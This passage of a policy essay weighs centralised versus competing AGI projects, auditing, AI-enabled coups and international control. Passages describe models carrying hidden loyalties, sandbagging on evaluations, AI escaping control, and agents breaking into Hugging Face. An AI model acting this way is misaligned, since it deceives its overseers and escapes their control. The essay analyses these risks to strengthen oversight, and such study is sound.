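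Officials can also get what they want without issuing an order. Suppose a model earns $50 million a day. A 45-day suspension would cost its developer $2.25 billion, so the developer would concede a lot to avoid one, perhaps including access to its customers' data. If the threat of suspension worked, there would be no order to copy to Congress. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 followed a request, which a register of orders would not have recorded.

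The widest gap is the government's own use of AI. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Verifiers would therefore have no duty to look for what people who fear concentrated power worry about most, a government using AI against its own citizens. Limiting the bill's exclusion to "lawful" activity helps only if someone other than the government's own lawyers decides what is lawful.

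In his June essay, Amodei suggests some ways to address this problem, arguing that AI cannot safely be left entirely to either companies or governments. Courts or a legal review panel might hold an off switch for autonomous weapons, and the law would ban using such weapons domestically. Anyone facing government action would have a right to AI advice at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. As an Anthropic executive, Amodei has an obvious interest in limiting a government that had the power to withdraw his company's products, but the proposals would also protect many people outside the company.

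An auditor of the government's own conduct could not be part of the Commerce Department. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses verifiers and would also decide whether to stop a model, so one politician would control both the evidence and the sanction. The department's inspector general works for the president, who can fire inspectors general by email. The Government Accountability Office is better placed because it answers to Congress. The FRONTIER Act already provides for the office to report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry.

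Congress could add a second yearly report on whether verifiers and regulators are independent of the president. Officials and companies would have to keep separate records of every request to delay, limit or change a model, including informal requests. The office could then compare the two sets of records, as METR's investigators compared the message board with OpenAI's transcripts. Its security-cleared staff could read the secret records and report to the relevant committees. The office cannot overturn an order, so a company or citizen with a complaint would still have to go to court.

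## Would checks be enough for a single, centralised AI project?

The laws and bills on AI auditing assume that several companies will keep building the most capable models. The US government could instead merge their work into one project, or allow only one company to continue. According to Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a congressional commission called in 2024 for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be developed through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. AGI usually means AI that can match or exceed people in every kind of intellectual work. If only one project had AGI, no equally capable outsider could examine the project's claims.

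### The case for one project

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh the idea of a single project in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, a non-profit that studies the effects of very advanced AI. Competing companies have a reason to skimp on safety, because one that spends six months on tests may lose its lead. A single project would have no Western competitor. It could also pool the computing power now divided among companies. If that put it further ahead of China, it could pause without falling behind once AI was about as capable as people, before building far more capable systems. Its secrets might also be safer, since the government would have fewer systems to defend.

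Hadshar and Davidson doubt that all these benefits would appear. China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A government that founded the project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause. One large project would also attract more determined spies, and the government could instead help several companies protect themselves. Competition can even make AI safer, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and want to appear more responsible than their rivals.

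### Why rules are easier to remove than rivals

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. A single project would have more resources than any one of several competitors and would work more closely with the government. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have only weaker AI.

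Lawmakers could write rules against each of these effects, ordering the project to sell access to its models, publish its risk assessments and stay out of politics. But such checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", as Hadshar and Davidson put it, and so easier to reverse. A company that withholds its best model loses customers to competitors, but a single project would lose nothing unless somebody enforced the rule. The government that would have to enforce it may also be running the project. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that came close to ensuring that a project would keep obeying its checks once it was powerful enough to ignore them.

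Suppose the government has a 10 percent chance each year of dropping an important check, perhaps during a war scare. The check then has a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years (0.9 to the tenth power). Competition can also end, through mergers, a government order, or one company's sudden lead. If that were equally likely, rivals would protect the public no longer than the check would. Hadshar and Davidson's argument therefore depends on rivals being harder to remove than checks. They probably are while several companies have their own money, customers and lawyers, but they may not be once one company can automate its research and leave the others far behind.

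Rivals also check only what they or their customers can see. A customer can tell that one chatbot writes better code than another, but not whether either has a secret loyalty. No competitor warned anyone before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. So competition does not remove the need for auditors, though it gives them other experts to consult and other models to work with.

Hadshar and Davidson call their work a rough note and say it is "very unclear" whether centralisation would be good or bad. They say they might be wrong if only a central project could protect its models from theft, if regulation would fail to restrain competing companies, or if China would have too few chips to respond. They put the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10 percent, lower than many of their colleagues put it. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher has more reason to accept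 concentrated power in exchange for less racing. Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a good version of either arrangement would be better than a bad version of the other.

### How advanced AI weakens ordinary checks

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that once AI surpasses the best human experts at hacking, weapons design and political strategy, leaders could stop depending on people who might refuse their orders.

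A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out, so he might not need to automate the whole army. Davidson and colleagues propose training AI to follow the law and dividing command of military AI so that no one person controls enough machines for a coup. An auditor would have to read the full instructions the developers trained the AI to follow, and test what it does when a leader's order breaks the law. They would also have to find out how many machines each person can command, and who can change those permissions. No test can settle whom the machines should obey in a constitutional crisis, when the president and the courts disagree about what the law is.

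Secret loyalties are harder to find, because the written instructions may be proper. The head of an AI company could order obedient AI researchers to build a secret loyalty into the next model, which could pass it on to its successors. By the time an army inspects the software for its drones, the tampering may have happened several model generations earlier. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to examine a model's internals, its training data, the training code and the history of changes to that code. They also want separate teams to control different stages of development. The auditor then has to verify that these records account for the whole model and that nobody tampered with the AI systems that helped to build it. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a model's weights, can show that nobody has altered the model since the audit, but not that the audited model was free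 of secret loyalties.

A few people could also keep the best AI for themselves. The head of a project might claim that a new model is too dangerous for anyone else to use, and then use it to plan a coup or hack the army's machines. Davidson and colleagues propose giving several groups access to the most powerful AI abilities, logging who uses them, and requiring more than one person's permission to use a model without safety restrictions. An auditor would have to account for every version of the model and all the computing power, because the log may omit the most important user. Tests might not reveal the abilities available to the leader, since a model secretly loyal to the leader could deliberately do badly on them.

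All three problems are worse with a single project. If several projects have similar abilities, an army can buy from more than one and use each supplier's AI to monitor the others'. With only one project, every institution depends on the same supplier, and nobody outside it may know enough to detect its latest methods of hiding an AI's loyalty. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks.

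They accept that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. But they think some leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and that even removable safeguards make such opportunities rarer. Removing a safeguard may also alert others in time for them to object.

### Should overseers have the same AI as the leaders?

Madison wanted each branch of government to have a means of defence that matched the danger of attack. An auditor with last year's AI may be no match for a project leader with this year's. Davidson and colleagues propose that overseers should share many of the leaders' AI capabilities, with different rules for different abilities:

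- AI research: employees and auditors should have access, so that nobody can create a secret loyalty too sophisticated for the others to find.
- Strategy: these abilities should usually be public. Where that is too dangerous, employees, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments should still have them.
- Hacking: the first users should be the people who protect critical systems, under close monitoring by several groups.
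- Weapons: few people should have access, but several government bodies should supervise how they use it.

Equal access to a model does not guarantee equal power. Suppose a project runs a million copies of its best model and the audit office can run only a thousand. Each of the office's copies would then have to check the work of a thousand of the project's. The office could examine a random sample instead, but a sample may miss the one conversation in which a leader plans a coup. A rule on equal access would therefore also have to guarantee the office enough computing power.

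A greater difficulty is that the overseer's AI would come from the project it oversees, so it would share any secret loyalty in the project's other models. An older model might be too weak to check the newer ones, and a single project might have no second team to train a separate model. A national project could pay for a second team with its own staff, managers and training data, but this would give up some of the savings from pooling resources, and the team would need protection from the first team's boss.

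Sharing the AI also gives more people the chance to misuse or leak it. An opposition party with a superhuman political strategist might use it to win elections rather than to scrutinise the government. This would matter less if every party had one than if only the president did. Sharing a method of making a deadly virus would not reduce the danger in this way, because one careless or malicious user is enough to cause a disaster.

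### Where the final check lies

Every design for an AGI project has to give someone the power to stop it against its leaders' wishes. Four proposals give that power to different people.

| Design | Number of leading projects | Who could stop a project |
|---|---|---|
| Government project with a safety board | One | The board or the President |
| Central training project with private sellers | One | The government that set its limits |
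| Open global investment | One or several | Shareholders, the host government and possibly foreign governments |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Several, in more than one country | National regulators, or a rival country as a last resort |

Hastings-Woodhouse designs safety features for a project under direct US government control without taking a view on whether it should exist. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority. Before training a larger model or using a new one inside the project, staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the step is safe. A supermajority of the board would have to approve it. Any technician could stop a training run immediately, but longer pauses would need approval from more senior staff. The President could also stop training, and a special inspector general could audit the project.

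These features guard better against an unsafe AI than against an untrustworthy leader. An AI that does exactly what its director wants could pass every technical safety test. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power outside the scope of the paper, apart from asking the project to plan for an attempted coup by insiders. The proposed responses are an emergency shutdown or military intervention, and the second would work only if the project's AI did not already run the military. The board is also vulnerable to the President. One model for it is a nuclear safety board whose members the President nominates and the Senate confirms. After *Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the members of a board with binding powers over an executive project.

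Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting a central project to the first, most expensive stage of training and to safety tests. It would have to share models almost as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. This would give the public better access to AI and stop the project from controlling every use of it. But the companies would depend on the project for models. If it delayed one by six months, they could complain to the government but could not buy a similar model elsewhere. The companies' models might also all inherit the same secret loyalty, since the project would have done the original training.

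The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers private ownership. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he sets out a plan in which people and governments around the world could buy shares in one or more AGI companies, which would remain subject to the laws of their host country. The company and the government would each have considerable power, and investors would have a financial reason to resist if the government tried to seize the company. Bostrom also suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys to the company's data centres, which would run only while enough of these countries kept sending approval. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed approval from at least four, any six countries could stop the project by not sending approval, but five could not.

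Wide ownership protects the public less well than it protects the company from the government, because shareholders who expect enormous profits may tolerate an abuse by the company that makes them richer. The second group in Weingast's coordination game similarly stays quiet if the ruler pays it enough. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence. The keys are a stronger check, because they could work even if the shareholders and the host government both sided with the company. But Bostrom proposes them mainly to protect foreign investors, and countries could use them to bargain over money as well as to prevent a coup. They also work only if the company cannot bypass the hardware.

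### Plan A and the public as auditor

In July 2026, the non-profit AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay AI far more capable than humans until 2040. *AI 2040* calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, force companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two countries would move nearly all their AI chips into licensed data centres, and each could send auditors to inspect the other's centres.

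The *AI 2040 transparency plan* relies on auditors for some things but does not leave the final judgment to them. It would make nearly all AI research public, including code, experiments and training records. Model weights would stay secret. The research centres could send out only about one megabyte of data per second, and everyone could see what they sent. At that speed, a thief would need almost four months to smuggle out a ten-terabyte model, even using the whole connection.

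Secret loyalties would be much harder to create if anyone could search the record of how a company had trained its model. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives an example of how a small group of auditors might fail. Suppose American companies train a political bias into their models. The American auditors may share the bias, and the Chinese auditors may be too busy to notice it or may not care. A dishonest company would also find it harder to predict what the public might look for than what a few inspectors would.

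Openness would spread power by helping competitors catch up, but it would also spread knowledge to secret projects. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* roughly estimates that about 67 percent of new algorithmic ideas would leak to secret projects, compared with about 47 percent if auditors published only redacted reports. The plan accepts the extra leakage because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects. It expects leading AI companies and much of the US government to object. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a member of METR's staff, predicts that the world will probably have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors.

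The critique *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes between the two governments. Each could destroy the other's AI chips, as nuclear powers can destroy each other's cities. But radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. The plan would also give governments physical access to the computers that process most people's conversations with AI. One of the plan's authors replied that the alternatives would leave fewer companies and countries with leading AI, and so worsen surveillance. That may be true, but governments strong enough to carry out the plan could keep the inspections and drop the privacy rules.

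### The failed atomic monopoly of 1946

The United States proposed a supervised monopoly over a dangerous technology in 1946. That March, a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, published a plan for the international control of atomic energy. Advisers led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company, had written most of it with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

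The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued that inspectors alone could not prevent countries from building bombs. If each country ran its own uranium plants, inspectors would have to guess whether it meant them for electricity or for weapons. The report proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Any country operating such a plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever its reasons. The authority would do its own research, so that its staff understood the technology as well as anyone. It would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would still have plants.

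Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to present the plan, took a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He had added a rule that no country could veto punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed that countries first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then discuss controls. It also insisted on keeping its veto. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the talks failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

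The Baruch Plan failed because each side would have had to trust the other before the checks existed. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while only the Americans had bombs, and it expected America's friends to have a majority in the new authority. The Americans feared giving up their bombs before anyone could verify what the Soviet Union was doing. Better terms might not have helped, since Stalin already had a bomb programme and wanted to catch up. The idea still has supporters, including Rufo Guerreschi, who heads a coalition of non-governmental organisations and is campaigning for a US-China treaty on AI inspired by the plan.

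A national AI project would not need a foreign rival's consent, but the order of steps matters here too. Before a merger, Congress can refuse to fund it and companies can refuse to cooperate, but both have less leverage afterwards. The board, the auditors and any keys held by outsiders should therefore be working before the companies hand over their chips and models, because a promise to add them later would depend on the goodwill of the project's leaders.

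### An auditor finds that the leader has the best model

Suppose an auditor at one of four competing AI companies checks the access records and finds that only the chief executive has used the newest model in the past three weeks. The chief executive says it is too dangerous for anyone else to use. The other three companies' models are about three months behind.

The auditor tells the board and the regulator within the hour. By the end of the day, the regulator orders the company to suspend the chief executive's access and warns the other companies, which can use their own models to search government systems for signs of hacking and to check whether the chief executive's explanation makes sense. Within a week, the army and other customers can start moving important work to another supplier, which makes it easier for the regulator to close the first company's data centres if the chief executive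 disobeys. The rivals may be too eager to help, since they would gain from a competitor's closure even if the alarm were false.

Suppose the same thing happens in a single government project. The auditor can still reach the board and the President within an hour. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an emergency channel modelled on a US intelligence system that cut the time to deliver urgent warnings from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. But the news may go no further, because the project is secret. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman didn't learn of it until he became president.

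The board could withdraw its permission to use the model, and the President could order staff to turn it off. Stopping a training run would not be enough, because the director is using a model that is already trained. Someone at the data centre would have to cut off the director's access, and that person should not work for the director. Delay would matter more than in an ordinary investigation. Davidson and colleagues think that advanced AI could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day, so if the board takes three days to meet, each copy of the model could do between three months' and three years' worth of thinking before the vote.

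Nobody outside the project has a similar model, so the board must rely on its own experts or on AI that the director may have tampered with. The President has a reason to hesitate before closing the data centres, because that would cut off every government office that uses the project's AI. If the President and the director are working together, the auditor has to turn to Congress or the courts. Congress might take weeks to hold a secret hearing, and a court can act only if somebody brings a case. By then the President and the director may be strong enough to ignore both institutions, and the threat of later punishment would not deter them.

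Rivals would help much less if they were two years behind, or if the President could order all of them to cooperate. But an order to four companies has to pass through more managers, lawyers and engineers than an order to one, and any of them might refuse or tell the public.

A single project could copy some of these advantages. A rule could forbid anyone to use a new model for more than, say, two days unless the auditor and a second team also had access. Enforcing this rule would not require judging the director's motives, just as the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed controls that would not require inspectors to guess a country's intentions. The hardware could also require fresh approval from several overseers every day, so that a slow board would delay the director instead of allowing more time to act.

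### Could one checked project be safer than many unchecked ones?

The best argument for centralisation is that competition may prevent some abuses but cause other disasters. Bostrom, who takes no side on the number of companies, points out that a developer can stop to add safeguards only if nobody less careful is close behind. Having several projects also means more leaders who might try to seize power and more sets of secrets to steal. Skilled auditors are scarce, and 60 of them could examine one project far more thoroughly than they could examine five.

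Suppose, for illustration, that each of five competing projects has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophic accident and a 3 percent chance that its leader tries to seize power. If rivals and other outsiders stop 90 percent of these attempts, the total risk is about 6.4 percent a year. A single project that takes more care might have a 2 percent chance of an accident, lower than the five projects' combined accident risk. If its leader also has a 3 percent chance of attempting a coup, and nobody could stop it, the total risk is about 5 percent. Under these assumptions, the single project would be safer even with no checks.

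The result changes if power is more tempting when it is easier to seize, as Davidson and colleagues suspect. If the chance of an attempt rises to 10 percent and the project's checks stop half the attempts, the total risk is about 7 percent, higher than with five competitors. The checks would have to stop at least 56 percent of attempts to make the single project safer. Nobody has reliable estimates for these figures. The total risk also gives a catastrophic accident and a coup equal weight, although a short dictatorship would be better than human extinction and a permanent one might be nearly as bad.

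The comparison is also between a well-audited single project and badly audited competitors. A government able to audit one project could use the same laws to audit five companies, though with fewer experts for each. Hadshar and Davidson note that good versions of both arrangements depend on a competent government, so the choice may often be between two well-run systems or between two badly run ones. The argument for centralisation is strongest where a government cannot restrain companies racing each other but could reliably restrain its own project. The CIA's resistance to the Senate gives reason to doubt that a secret government project would be easy to restrain.

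Merging projects is also easier than separating them. A government could combine several companies by law and move their models to one site within months. To undo the merger, it would have to rebuild independent companies with their own staff, chips and research, probably against the wishes of the project's leaders. A government that is unsure whether to merge can therefore gain by waiting, but only if the companies do not cause a disaster in the meantime. It could use the time to set up the auditors a single project would need and test them on the existing companies.
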